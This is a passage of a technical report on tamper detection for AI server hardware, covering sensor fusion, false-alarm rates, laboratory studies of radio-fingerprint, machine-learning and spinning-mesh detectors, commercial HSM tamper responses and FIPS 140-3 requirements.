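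The most extreme response to an alarm is to destroy the chip permanently. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to do this, from blowing fuses inside the chip to igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on its surface. The 9% threshold would rule out destruction for nearly every alarm in the example fleet. Destruction would make more sense if an operator expected an adversary to get hold of the hardware, because real intrusions would then be much more common.

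Halak and colleagues criticise existing designs for responding in the same way to every trigger, which can put a system out of service unnecessarily. Their prototype has layers of response and a recovery procedure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers how to respond to signals in computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. Waiting for more evidence works for tamper sensors only if the attacker cannot finish during the wait.

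### Checking that the sensors still work

These calculations assume that every sensor is working. If one of three sensors fails silently, a two-of-three rule requires both remaining sensors to trigger, and detection falls from 97.2% to 81%. If two fail, the system can't raise an alarm.

How long a failure goes unnoticed depends on how often somebody tests the sensor. A sensor that fails once in ten years on average and is tested yearly will be dead about 5% of the time, because a failure lasts half a year on average before the test reveals it. Daily testing would reduce this to about 0.014%. In a guide to perimeter alarms, the NRC notes that several worthwhile commercial systems have little or no self-checking circuitry, and says sites using them should test each segment periodically.

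Inside a server, one component can often test another. The circuit can flash a small lamp and check that the light sensor responds. When the fans speed up, vibration and the pressure difference should both rise, and when a training job starts, the temperature should rise too. An accelerometer at rest should read 1 g. If a sensor doesn't give the expected reading, a component has failed or someone has interfered with it.

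The system must then count the faulty sensor as either quiet or triggered. If it counts as quiet, an attacker gains by breaking it. If it counts as triggered, either of the other two sensors can raise the alarm alone. This gives 99% detection but raises the daily chance of a false alarm in that enclosure from 0.03% to about 2%. Counting the faulty sensor as triggered is safer as long as staff repair it quickly.

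O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several protective measures that check and trigger each other. An attacker would find such a system harder to study because they couldn't analyze each measure separately. But if one sensor's false alarm can trigger the others, their false alarms can have a common cause. It is safer to let sensors check whether the others are working while keeping their votes separate.

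Adding tamper sensors could increase the risks they are supposed to reduce, since each one needs wiring, software and maintenance, and every extra person who maintains them is another possible insider threat. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding security forces at nuclear sites can also backfire.

### Weighing the signals instead of counting them

A k-of-n rule gives every sensor equal weight, which wastes information if some are more reliable than others. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) describes the standard alternative, a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed signals if somebody is tampering, divided by their probability if nobody is. For a given limit on false alarms, no other rule for combining the signals is more likely to detect tampering.

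For independent sensors, the ratio is a product with one factor for each sensor. A sensor with detection probability *p* and false-alarm probability *f* contributes *p* ÷ *f* if it triggers and (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *f*) if it does not. In the example fleet, each sensor contributes 90 if it triggers and about 0.1 if it does not. When one of three sensors triggers, the ratio is therefore about 0.92, which is very slight evidence against tampering. This calculation assumes that an attack would normally trigger all three, so it is wrong if the attacker has prevented two of the sensors from triggering.

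The weights matter more when the sensors differ. Suppose that an enclosure has these three:

| Sensor | Detection | Daily false alarms | Factor if triggered | Factor if quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.05 |
| Light | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.10 |
| Temperature | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |

The ratio is about 71 when only the lid switch triggers, but 27 when the light and temperature sensors trigger and the lid switch does not. A rule that requires at least two of the three sensors to trigger would therefore raise an alarm only in the second case, even though the evidence of tampering is stronger in the first.

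Even a weighted vote discards information, because each sensor has already reduced its reading to yes or no. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls this hard fusion and contrasts it with soft fusion, which combines the measurements themselves. Soft fusion performs better but needs more data and better connections between the sensors. Neither requirement should be much of an obstacle inside a single server.

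In *Sensor Fusion for Intrusion Detection Under False Alarm Constraints*, Pugh, Kvam and Brewer tested soft fusion at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They placed eight passive infrared sensors around a shielded room and recorded the empty room for days to learn its normal background. Their software splits each sensor's signal into 1.28-second batches, breaks each batch into frequencies and measures how far the result is from the background, allowing for the background's usual variation. It then adds the eight distances and compares the total with a threshold.

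To test the method on a faint intrusion, the researchers took a recording of a person walking around the room and scaled it down until no sensor exceeded its manufacturer's alarm threshold. Any voting rule would have missed this event because no sensor raised an alarm. The combined distance still exceeded its threshold, which shows that signals too weak to trigger any single sensor can be detected together. The test was limited because the researchers created the faint signal in software, used eight sensors of the same type, and excluded rapid heating and cooling, which are normal in an AI data centre.

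They aimed for a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, because they had in mind systems where a false alarm could be catastrophic. Their printed formula for the threshold seems to use the probability of a false alarm where it should use the probability of no false alarm. As printed, it would allow about seven false alarms a year. The error is easy to correct and doesn't affect the principle.

Checking such a low rate is harder. Pugh and colleagues point out that without a mathematical model of the background, an operator who can accept one false alarm a year has to collect a year of data. A large AI fleet can collect data faster. Ten thousand similar enclosures produce more than 27 years of background recordings every day, although machines in the same hall share many disturbances.

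Fusion can also use the pattern of an event to help identify its cause. Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* describes a Sandia system that combines radar and video to distinguish intruders from moving foliage and bad weather around a perimeter fence. Software in a data hall must similarly distinguish a hand inside a server tray from a change in fan speed.

Engineers can let a machine-learning program find the weights from recorded examples, as Halak and colleagues did. The program needs examples of tampering, and since real cases are rare, most will come from attacks the engineers staged. It may not detect an attack that uses a method they didn't think of. Pugh and colleagues' approach needs only recordings of normal operation, so it can detect an unfamiliar attack, but it will also raise an alarm at any harmless event missing from those recordings.

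## Laboratory tests of tamper detectors

Halak and colleagues tested their tamper-detection program, which uses machine learning, on a small computer in a box. A second group tested a detector that monitors a server with radio waves, and a third tested one that spins a mesh around the hardware. Each group had designed the detector it tested.

### Sorting attacks with machine learning

Each reading from Halak and colleagues' sensors contains ten numbers: temperature, pressure, humidity, four measures of light, and acceleration along three axes. The researchers recorded 10,000 readings in each of six situations. Two were normal, one with the box indoors and one with it outdoors, and four were attacks: heating, freezing, drilling and lifting the lid. They built three copies of the equipment because the attacks damaged it.

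The program works in two stages. The first stage has a separate model for each situation, trained only on readings from that situation, and each model draws a boundary around them. If a new reading falls inside two boundaries, a second-stage model trained on all the situations chooses between the two. A reading that fits none of the boundaries can count as an unknown attack. The training data did not include repeated shaking of the box, and the program classified it as an unknown attack when the researchers tried it.

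The chosen model of normal indoor conditions was about 96% accurate. All the candidate models rejected every reading in a test set that contained only attacks, and the attack models rejected every normal reading. The errors were therefore probably normal readings that the program failed to recognise as normal.

These figures may be too optimistic for a new machine. Readings taken moments apart in the same box resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 separate attacks. Halak and colleagues do not report testing the models on any box other than the one that supplied the training data. The finished prototype also handled a demonstration of each attack correctly, but they do not say how many times they repeated each one, so its detection probability is unknown.

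### A response in stages

The prototype sleeps until a motion sensor triggers, then reads the other sensors and classifies the situation. If it finds an attack, it texts the owner and takes a first protective step. It then checks again, and takes a second, more drastic step only if the attack is still going on.

| Attack detected | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Heating or unknown | Suspend sensitive work and move the keys to tamper-proof memory | Delete the keys and power down |
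| Freezing, drilling or open lid | Overwrite the keys in working memory | Power down |

If a false heating alarm ends before the second check, it only interrupts the system, which can then retrieve its keys and continue. A false drilling alarm destroys the keys immediately, so someone has to supply new ones.

Halak and colleagues show that some false alarms can do less harm, but their data don't support their claim that their system reduces false alarms. They did not run the system for weeks and count the alarms, or run a conventional detector beside it for comparison. They compare it with security meshes only in a table of features.

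The 96% figure could also mean frequent false alarms. If the program took a reading every second and misjudged 4% of the normal ones, it would raise about 3,500 false alarms a day. Requiring a second check to agree would leave about 140 if the errors were independent, but the cause of the first error may well still be present at the second check. Having the system sleep until something moves would reduce the number further in a quiet room, but would help less in a busy data hall, where movement would often wake it.

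The motion sensor also creates a weakness, because an attacker who avoids triggering it avoids the other sensors too. A rule that requires every sensor to trigger has the same weakness. Slowly warming the whole room might not wake the system.

### Deliberately misleading inputs

Halak and colleagues also looked for a way to fool their program, assuming an attacker who knew all its models and responses. This attacker would want drilling to look like heating, because the first response to heating leaves keys in working memory. That might give the attacker time to drill through the case and freeze the memory before the system overwrites it.

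The researchers heated and drilled a box at the same time and recorded the readings. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces artificial readings and a competing program classifies readings as real or artificial. The first program then produced 50,000 artificial readings of a combined attack. The tamper detector misclassified 8% of them.

The researchers then added artificial readings to the training data and retrained the second-stage model, which correctly classified all the misleading readings in its test. This shows that the system can learn to resist a trick its designers already know about. An attacker could look for a different combination, such as cooling while drilling, and the researchers didn't test the retrained model against new tricks. They also left out attacks that use electromagnetic radiation or disturb the supply voltage.

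### A radio fingerprint

In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) monitored the whole inside of a metal case with two antennas. One antenna transmits, and the other receives a mixture of echoes from the walls, boards and cables. Anything that moves inside the case or enters it changes the mixture. Because metal reflects radio waves, this includes a metal probe inserted through a drilled hole that admits almost no light.

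Their main instrument measures the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. The resulting pattern serves as a fingerprint of the case and its contents. The system records a reference fingerprint while the case is known to be intact, then compares each new one with it. If *a* is the strength at one frequency now and *b* is the strength in the reference, the difference at that frequency is

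*d* = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

*d* is zero when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. A 10% drop in strength gives about 0.006, and a 50% drop gives 0.2. Because *d* depends only on the ratio of the two strengths, a faint frequency counts as much as a strong one. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

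To choose the threshold, the researchers needed to know how much a thin needle changes the fingerprint and how much a server's own fans and heat change it.

### From an empty box to a running server

The researchers began with an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 cm. A robot lowered metal needles through small pre-drilled holes in the lid so that each insertion could be repeated exactly. A needle 0.3 mm thick had no noticeable effect until it was about 10 mm inside. Beyond that, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the depth. In a test of 21 holes along the line between the antennas, the system could detect needles as thin as 0.1 mm at a depth of 16 mm.

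The first centimetre from a metal wall is hard to monitor because the radio field is weak there. Staat and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the insensitive layer is a quarter of a wavelength deep, which is about 8 mm at 9 GHz and nearly 4 cm at 2 GHz. They warn that an attacker might reach the underside of a server's main board through the bottom of the case. An AI compute tray is 4.4 cm high, so much of it would be close to a wall. The rule may not hold in such a flat space, which is one reason to test a real tray.

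A real server also absorbs more of the signal than an empty box, so there are fewer echo paths for a needle to disturb. The researchers' measure of how long the echoes last was 69 nanoseconds in the empty box, 9 with a circuit board inside, and 3.6 in the server.

For the realistic test, the researchers used a Dell PowerEdge 2850, an old air-cooled server two rack units high. Its internal parts left only 170 of the holes in the lid usable, and the long test was limited to the 117 in the area that the antennas covered well. For ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a needle while the processors alternated between idling and full load about every three hours. The needle was 1 mm thick and went 40 mm deep, ten times as thick and two and a half times as deep as the thinnest needle in the empty box.

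Changes in workload clearly affected the readings, some frequencies much more than others. Before the test, the researchers had recorded 300 fingerprints under random workloads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied the most. This step needs no examples of tampering, so a manufacturer could do it for each server without drilling any holes.

With the threshold set just high enough to avoid every false alarm, the system detected the needle in 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, or 97 to 99%. With a pair of radio chips costing less than $5 each instead of the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle in 90 to 108 holes, or 77 to 92%. These rates exclude holes in areas that the antennas reached poorly. If the system with the laboratory instrument missed every needle in those areas, its detection rate over all 170 usable holes would be about two-thirds. More antennas might cover those areas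 better.

### What ten days can show about false alarms

The test produced no false alarms because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the normal readings, so that none would exceed it. In a different week, a hotter room or an ageing fan might push a normal reading above the threshold and cause a false alarm.

Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of *r* a day, the chance of seeing none in ten days is e^(−10*r*). This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3, so the test could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one false alarm every three days. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 servers would have about 3,000 false alarms a day. Showing with the same confidence that a server has less than a 1% chance of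 a false alarm per day, as in the earlier example, would take about 300 server-days without one, such as ten days on 30 servers.

Staat and colleagues left tests under the cold, humidity and shocks of transport for later work, although they want the system to protect servers in the supply chain. Switching on the power supply and starting the server changed the fingerprint abruptly, so a system that guards a server both in storage and in use may need more than one reference fingerprint. The system also needs a battery, because after a loss of power it can no longer rule out tampering.

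The simulated attack was also limited to metal needles. An attacker might instead use a plastic rod carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less. But a real attacker would first have to drill holes, which the researchers think might itself be detectable. Opening the lid changed the fingerprint far more than a needle did.

The system is also slow. It averages ten fingerprints, each of which takes about a quarter of a second, so a measurement takes about 2.5 seconds. That is fast enough to notice a technician at work, but not to respond within milliseconds. Most of the measuring equipment was outside the case, where an attacker could have disconnected it.

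### A surface that changes the echoes

In 2025, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues added a reconfigurable reflecting surface to the method, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors that can each reflect a wave normally or turn its crests into troughs. Changing the reflectors' settings changes how the echoes combine inside the case.

The original system's signal covers 7 GHz of the radio spectrum and may interfere with other users, so researchers also tested the system with a narrower band. They put the antennas and the surface in a desktop computer and inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion with the full 7 GHz, but missed 77% with a 20 MHz band at one frequency. Each needle position affects different frequencies, and a narrow band may not include them.

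A fan makes the narrow band harder to use. The researchers tested 50 random settings of the surface, then searched for one that kept the signal as steady as possible while the fan was running. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues report these results for a 20 MHz band:

| Surface setting | Fan when threshold was set | Fan during test | Normal measurements causing false alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
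| Random (average) | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random (average) | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
| Random (average) | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | Off | Off | 0% | 25% |
| Optimised | Off | On | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | On | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the threshold must be either so low that the fan constantly sets off false alarms or so high that the system misses most needles. The optimised setting largely solves this problem, raising detection from 23% to 77% with the fan running and no false alarms.

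That is a large gain, but the comparison is with random settings of the same surface, not with having no surface. The 2.4% in the table is the rate per measurement, so a system taking one measurement a second would have about 2,000 false alarms a day. It therefore still needs a threshold that allows for the fan. The experiment used one fan, whereas an air-cooled AI server has many, and their speeds vary.

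The newer system's test used a thinner needle, a shallower insertion and a much narrower band than the test in which the other system detected at least 97% of needles in the server, so the 77% result doesn't show that the newer system is worse.

The surface can also help against an attacker who transmits a signal to hide the needle. Using an identical computer, the attacker could measure how a needle changes the echoes, then transmit a signal that cancels the change. The researchers simulated this attack using their measurements and assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the cancelling signal could be fed straight into the receiver. Without the surface, the cancellation would probably hide the needle from the system. When the surface used random settings unknown to the attacker, the attacker could cancel only an average change. The detection rate then exceeded 90% with a band of 320 MHz,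 the width of the widest channels in recent Wi-Fi.

The researchers treated these benefits separately and left for later work the task of finding many settings that all suppress fan noise and can still be chosen at random. They also did not repeat the ten-day test, so it is unclear how long an optimised setting keeps working as the computer ages.

### A mesh that never stops moving

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) proposes replacing the fine, fixed security mesh with a coarse one that spins. The mesh is on a cage of ordinary circuit boards that rotates around the stationary computer. The paper calls this device an inertial HSM.

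To work on the mesh, an attacker has to either stop it or move with it. An accelerometer on the cage detects any attempt to stop it. Its readings depend on the speed of rotation because the force needed to keep an object moving in a circle rises with the square of the speed:

acceleration = (2π*f*)² × *r*

where *f* is the number of turns per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 turns a minute and 10 cm from the axis, the acceleration is about 110 g. At 500 turns a minute it is a quarter of that, so even an ordinary sensor would detect the slowdown.

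Götte and Scheuermann put the accelerometer on the cage because other measurements of its speed are easier to fake. An attacker could fool a magnetic or optical speed sensor from outside, or cut the shaft so that the motor's speed reading stayed normal while the mesh stood still.

Moving with the mesh is also difficult. A person spinning at 1,000 turns a minute would experience about five times the acceleration that humans can tolerate for even a few seconds. A robot could survive it, but would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.05 turns a minute to stay within a 5 mm patch for ten seconds, if the mesh were 10 cm from the axis. It would then have to cut an opening all the way around the mesh, because a single small hole would sweep past the stationary computer inside.

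The shaft is the weak point because it has to pass through the mesh, which moves slowly near the axis. Götte and Scheuermann suggest protecting the opening with a second spinning disc, but they did not build one. The rotation also does not prevent attacks through the network or attacks that read electromagnetic emissions from a distance.

### What the spinning prototype measured

The prototype had room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers, and a motor from a small drone turned the cage. A lamp shone on solar cells on the cage to power its circuit, and an infrared link carried its data. Power and data transmission both kept working above 1,000 turns a minute, but the device vibrated, so the researchers had to clamp it to a workbench.

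The accelerometer test was a single run of about 35 minutes in which the rotation speed increased in steps. The sensor's readings were compared with the acceleration calculated from a separate measurement of the speed. After correction for the sensor's fixed errors, the two agreed to within 0.5% above 300 rpm. At 95 rpm the error was about 8%.

An error of 0.5% in acceleration corresponds to an error of 0.25% in speed, or 2.5 rpm at 1,000 rpm. The sensor is therefore much more precise than necessary to detect somebody halving the speed. However, the researchers calculated the corrections from the same run they used to check the accuracy. They also read the sensor only ten times a second, which may be too slow to detect an attacker who can jam the cage suddenly.

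They did not test any tampering, such as braking the cage, drilling through the mesh or reaching the computer through the shaft opening. For the accelerometer measurements, they removed the vertical strips of mesh that join the top and bottom of the cage. The experiment supports the claim that an accelerometer can measure the rotation, but the claim that the device resists attackers is based on calculations.

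Götte and Scheuermann argue that a knock or an earthquake would rarely cause a false alarm in a sensor that normally reads about 100 g, since even the severe 2011 earthquake in Japan reached only about 0.3 g. This is a good argument about shaking, but false alarms could also come from a worn bearing, a failed motor or dust on the infrared link.

### Spinning a mesh around an AI server

The design is easier to cool than a fixed mesh, which has to cover every point all the time. A spinning mesh only has to pass over each point once per turn, so it can have long gaps for air. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a chip behind an ordinary mesh set in resin could give off only about 30 W before it got too hot, compared with 600 W for a chip with a good air cooler. That would be a big improvement for a key store, but NVIDIA's B200 would need still more cooling, since it gives off up to 1,200 W according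 to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

Liquid coolant, power and all the data cables would have to pass through the shaft. The prototype's shaft was a brass tube 6 mm wide, narrow enough to hinder an attacker. A shaft for a compute tray's connections would be much wider and would enlarge the opening where the mesh is weakest.

The shape of a tray is also poorly suited to a rotating cage. A cage turning around the long axis of a tray 45 cm wide needs a diameter of more than 45 cm, so a tray one rack unit high would take up more than ten rack units. Ten stacked trays could share a cage about 63 cm across, which wastes less space, but staff would have to stop the cage and expose all ten trays to repair one.

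The power needed to turn the cage rises quickly with its size. Götte and Scheuermann allow 10 W for the motor, noting that an industrial fan 25 cm across uses 6.6 W. For rotors of the same shape and speed, the power lost to air resistance is proportional to the fifth power of the diameter, so a cage 45 cm across would need about 125 W. Turning it more slowly, with the same acceleration at its edge as the smaller rotor, would reduce that to about 50 W, less than 1% of the heat from a 5.6 kW tray. A power cut is a larger problem, because a 100 Wh laptop battery would keep the cage turning for only about two hours.

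The bearings would also have to last, since at 1,000 turns a minute the cage would turn about 5.3 billion times in ten years. The accelerometer might detect extra vibration from a failing bearing early enough for the device to transfer its keys to a spare and shut down safely. Staff could then open and repair it, which they can't do with an HSM set in resin. Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving a trusted technician a digital permit to stop one device during a set period, which would suit a data centre where repairs are routine.

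### How the experiments compare

| | Halak and colleagues | Staat and colleagues | Shaygan Tabar and colleagues | Götte and Scheuermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Small computer in a box | Running air-cooled server | Desktop computer with a fan | Spinning prototype, partly without its mesh |
| Simulated tampering | Heating, freezing, drilling, lid opening | Metal needles, lid opening | Metal needles, simulated signal cancellation | None |
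| Duration | Not reported | 10 days for the main test | Not reported | About 35 minutes for the accelerometer |
| Sample | 3 boxes, 10,000 readings per situation | 1 server, 117 holes in the main test | 1 computer, 250 positions | 1 prototype, 1 run |
| Baseline | Other classification programs | Readings without a needle | Random surface settings | Calculated acceleration |
| False alarms | No rate in service | Zero by choice of threshold | Zero by choice of threshold, or 2.4% of measurements with the fan switched on later | Not tested |

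Staat and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for AI hardware because it used a working server, ran for ten days and reported how many insertions the system missed. Halak and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, but on equipment that is much less like an AI server.

None of these results comes from an independent tester. Staat, Zenger and Paar worked on both the first radio study and the 2025 one, so the second was not an outside replication. Zenger is also affiliated with a company, PHYSEC. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues mention a similar study by Awal and colleagues (2022), who also put antennas in a computer case to detect tampering, so interest in the method extends beyond the original team. Staat and colleagues suggest that a third party with full knowledge of a finished system should try to defeat it.

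### Repeating the tests on a liquid-cooled tray

Searches found no tamper tests from 2025 or 2026 on a liquid-cooled accelerator tray. The nearest experiment, *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025), deals with accidental leaks rather than tampering. It reports a detection score of 96.5%, using a measure that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures (citing Happel, 2026) among proposed ways to verify how AI hardware is used.

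The radio test is the most important one to repeat. A tray with fewer fans, or none, should have a steadier fingerprint. But large metal cold plates could shield parts of the tray from the antennas, and water in any plastic hoses would absorb radio waves at these frequencies. Openings for cables and coolant might also let outside signals in. A useful test would fix the threshold in advance, run on dozens of trays under real workloads, and include plastic probes and attacks from below.

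Laboratory tests should also include repairs. The radio system can record a new reference after staff open the tray, whereas a broken mesh has to be replaced. But if an insider attaches a probe during the repair, the new reference will include the probe and the system will treat it as normal. Someone the operator or inspector trusts would have to check the tray before the system records the reference.

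Halak and colleagues' classifier would need new training data and a new test. If trained only on data from their small computer, it could mistake the start of an AI training job for a heating attack. The new data would have to include workload changes, coolant faults and ordinary maintenance, and the test should use server trays that supplied none of the training data.

The accelerometer measurements from the spinning prototype do not need to be repeated on a tray, because they depend on the cage's speed and radius rather than on the hardware inside. A better first test would be to attack a complete prototype the size of a key store by braking the cage and trying to get through the mesh and the shaft opening.

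## Tamper sensors in products already in use

Manufacturers' manuals for hardware security modules (HSMs) list the events that trigger an alarm, how the device responds, and who can put it back into service. They contain little about detection probability or false-alarm rates, which the laboratory researchers tried to measure, but they do show which responses a company is willing to automate when a false alarm could make a customer lose its keys.

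### Thales Luna: lock first

Thales, a French defence and technology company, sells its Luna HSMs as plug-in cards and as rack-mounted appliances. Thales' *Tamper Events* lists overheating, removal of the card and chassis intrusion among the events that lock the card. Only the HSM's security officer, who administers the whole device, can then log in. By default, the officer has to clear the alarm before a reset returns the card to normal operation.

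The stored keys survive the lock, but applications may lose access to them. Some Luna models require staff to log in with physical tokens, and the card keeps a copy of the login data so that applications can keep working unattended. A tamper event erases that copy, so the token holders have to return and log in again.

Owners can turn on a harsher response that Thales calls "Decommission on Tamper", which deletes the card's partitions (the separate stores that hold customers' keys) and its user roles. The setting is off by default, which is sensible because the card counts overheating as tampering, and a failed fan can cause overheating too. But with the setting off, a security officer could open the chassis, clear the alarm alone and return the card to use.

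Thales warns that opening the chassis resets the card's hardware, including its connection to the host computer, so the card cannot report the intrusion and the host detects only a failed link. According to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, software on the host regularly checks that the card is still there and raises an alarm if it gets no answer for a set time. The card also records alarm events on a memory chip that keeps its contents without power, and the customer can later extract the record and send it to Thales for analysis.

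Someone watching live alerts would therefore see the same thing whether an intruder had opened the chassis or the card had broken. A missed heartbeat signal is ambiguous in the same way. Frequent hardware faults in an AI data centre would make the problem worse.

### Entrust nShield: erase first

Entrust, an American security company, makes the competing nShield range. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists four events that trigger the tamper response of its Solo XC card: abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage, low battery voltage and a failed sensor. The card then erases every secret it holds without further protection, enters an error state and flashes an LED code that identifies the cause.

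The list doesn't include drilling or cutting. Entrust relies on the hard resin around the circuit to slow those attacks and preserve the marks they leave. The active sensors detect extreme temperatures and voltages, which can disrupt a chip without marking the resin.

Entrust counts a failed sensor as tampering, which removes the incentive to break one. But this means an ordinary sensor fault also erases secrets. Staff then have to inspect the card and its surroundings. If they find a harmless cause, and their company's security policy allows it, they can restart the card. If they can't find the cause, Entrust tells them to treat the card as compromised and destroy it or send it back for destruction. An AI company would be reluctant to apply that rule to a compute tray with four working GPUs.

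If someone removes the Solo XC's battery, the card can't respond until it is next connected to mains power. A thief would have no reason to reconnect it, so until then the secrets depend on the resin for protection. If the card's security processor no longer starts when power returns, the secrets are never erased. Entrust therefore tells customers to watch for the LED signal that confirms erasure, and to destroy the card if it doesn't appear.

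The nShield Connect is a rack-mounted appliance with one of these cards inside. Its removable lid has a holographic seal and tamper switches, and baffles behind the vents block inserted objects. If someone opens the case, the appliance stops all cryptographic work. While the lid is off, the screen shows a warning and the buttons do nothing. The appliance resets to its factory state after someone closes the lid and restarts it.

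Restoring the keys requires a quorum of people holding administrator cards. This makes the erasure a more lasting sign of tampering than a warning light, because a lone insider cannot open the box and then return it to service. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes an older version that offered the operator a factory reset when the lid was closed but did not require one.

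The appliance logs the date and time of each tamper event. The tamper circuit has its own clock, so these times may differ slightly from those in other logs. The newer model described in Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* synchronises the two clocks, but small differences remain possible. An investigator matching a lid opening to camera pictures would have to allow for these differences. Entrust also gives instructions for tamper events that occurred in transit, which implies that the circuit can record an opening while the appliance is unplugged.

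### Fans, power supplies and movement

HSM makers differ in how much maintenance they allow without triggering a tamper alarm. On the nShield Connect, staff can replace the fan tray or a power supply without setting off the alarm, and movement and vibration don't set it off either. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes stricter rules for an appliance with an HSM inside. Anyone can undo a thumbscrew and clean the air filter, but opening the panel that holds the fans registers as tampering, as does lifting the lid.

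The HSM in that appliance then stops communicating. Thales says the "HSM Offline" alarm should reach administrators within 30 seconds, and the appliance restarts itself if the HSM doesn't respond for five minutes. A 30-second alarm leaves time to send a guard to stop a technician who needs two hours, but a thief who can remove a drive in less than a minute might be gone before the guard arrives.

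Entrust's arrangement suits an air-cooled AI server better, because fans wear out and staff have to reach them. It works only if a barrier separates the fans from the sensitive parts. Otherwise, someone could insert a probe through the opening left by a missing fan.

Payment HSMs, which protect card PINs and bank transactions, can be stricter about movement. According to its data sheet, the Thales payShield 10K has alarms for motion, voltage and temperature, and immediately erases sensitive data after any tamper attack. The data sheet does not list a lid switch. The power supplies and fans can be replaced while the unit is running, so the motion alarm presumably tolerates small jolts, but the data sheet gives no threshold.

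A motion alarm that erases keys would be hard to adopt in an AI rack, because technicians regularly pull out neighbouring trays, which could set it off. Thales doesn't normally specify how much vibration its Luna HSMs tolerate in operation, because it expects customers to install them in offices or data centres. Its vibration tests are meant to ensure that the devices survive shipping.

Some HSMs also let staff trigger the tamper response manually. Thales' *payShield 10K PS10-F Installation Quick start guide* (2021) shows an erase button and a tamper light on the case. On the ProtectServer External 2, another Thales model, staff turn a key in a lock on the rear panel. Thales' *Tampering or Decommissioning the HSM* explains that this destroys all key material and user settings. Manual erasure is useful when a guard sees intruders before any sensor detects them, but anyone who gets the lock's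 key can use it for sabotage.

| Product | Triggers | Response | Who can restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna card, default settings | Overheating, card removal, chassis intrusion | Locks and keeps its stored keys | The HSM security officer |
| Luna card, "Decommission on Tamper" on | The same | Deletes partitions and roles | The owner, by setting it up again |
| nShield Solo XC | Abnormal temperature or voltage, low battery, failed sensor | Erases unprotected secrets and enters an error state | Staff who find a harmless cause, if policy allows |
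| nShield Connect | Opening the case | Stops work and resets to factory state | A quorum of administrator-card holders |
| payShield 10K | Motion, abnormal voltage or temperature | Erases sensitive data | Staff who can reload the keys |

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

Buyers of HSMs usually look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for products that encrypt data. The standard takes most of its requirements from an international one, ISO/IEC 19790, and has four levels of physical security. For a device made of several chips, they are roughly these:

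| Level | Casing and tamper sensing | Extreme temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No requirement |
| 2 | An opaque casing with seals or other tamper evidence, or with pick-resistant locks | No requirement |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard resin; vents that prevent undetected probing; erasure when someone opens a door or removable cover | Either active protection or testing |
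| 4 | An envelope that detects cutting or drilling and triggers erasure | Active protection |

The standard calls active protection against extreme conditions "environmental failure protection". A circuit monitors temperature and voltage, and either shuts the device down or erases its unprotected secrets when a reading leaves the normal range. The alternative at Level 3 is "environmental failure testing", in which a laboratory takes the device beyond its normal range and checks that this doesn't compromise its security. A Level 3 device that passed this way may have no tamper sensor for temperature. The previous version, FIPS 140-2, required one or the other only at Level 4.

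At Level 3, the circuit that responds to an opened cover has to keep working as long as the device contains unprotected secrets. If those secrets stay in the device while it is unplugged, the circuit needs a battery. An ordinary server's lid switch often doesn't meet this requirement.

A certificate applies to a defined boundary, which may be smaller than the product. According to Entrust, the FIPS Level 3 boundary of the nShield Connect is the card inside it. The appliance's lid switches and baffles are outside that boundary, so the card's certificate is not evidence of how well they work.

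A certificate also does not measure how long a well-funded attacker would need. The laboratory checks a device against a list of requirements but does not report a detection probability, and the standard sets no maximum number of false alarms a year. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, which describes the Luna card under FIPS 140-2, concedes that an attacker with unlimited resources and a well-equipped engineering laboratory might be able to breach it. Thales adds that the attacker could not decipher the extracted data without the password or login tokens, and it makes the customer responsible for preventing theft. An HSM's casing therefore protects the keys in combination with a locked room and someone who would notice if the device went missing.

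If an AI operator required a compute tray to meet Level 3, every repair that removed the cover would erase the tray's unprotected keys. The erasure itself may do little harm, because a tray that has failed has usually already stopped its job, and staff can move work off a tray before planned maintenance. Deciding afterwards whether the tray is safe and giving it new keys would take more work.

### Ordinary servers stop at the log

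In an ordinary server, opening the lid usually only adds an entry to the BMC's event log or triggers an alert, and does not erase the keys. If the server is unplugged and has no battery-powered latch, the opening is not logged.

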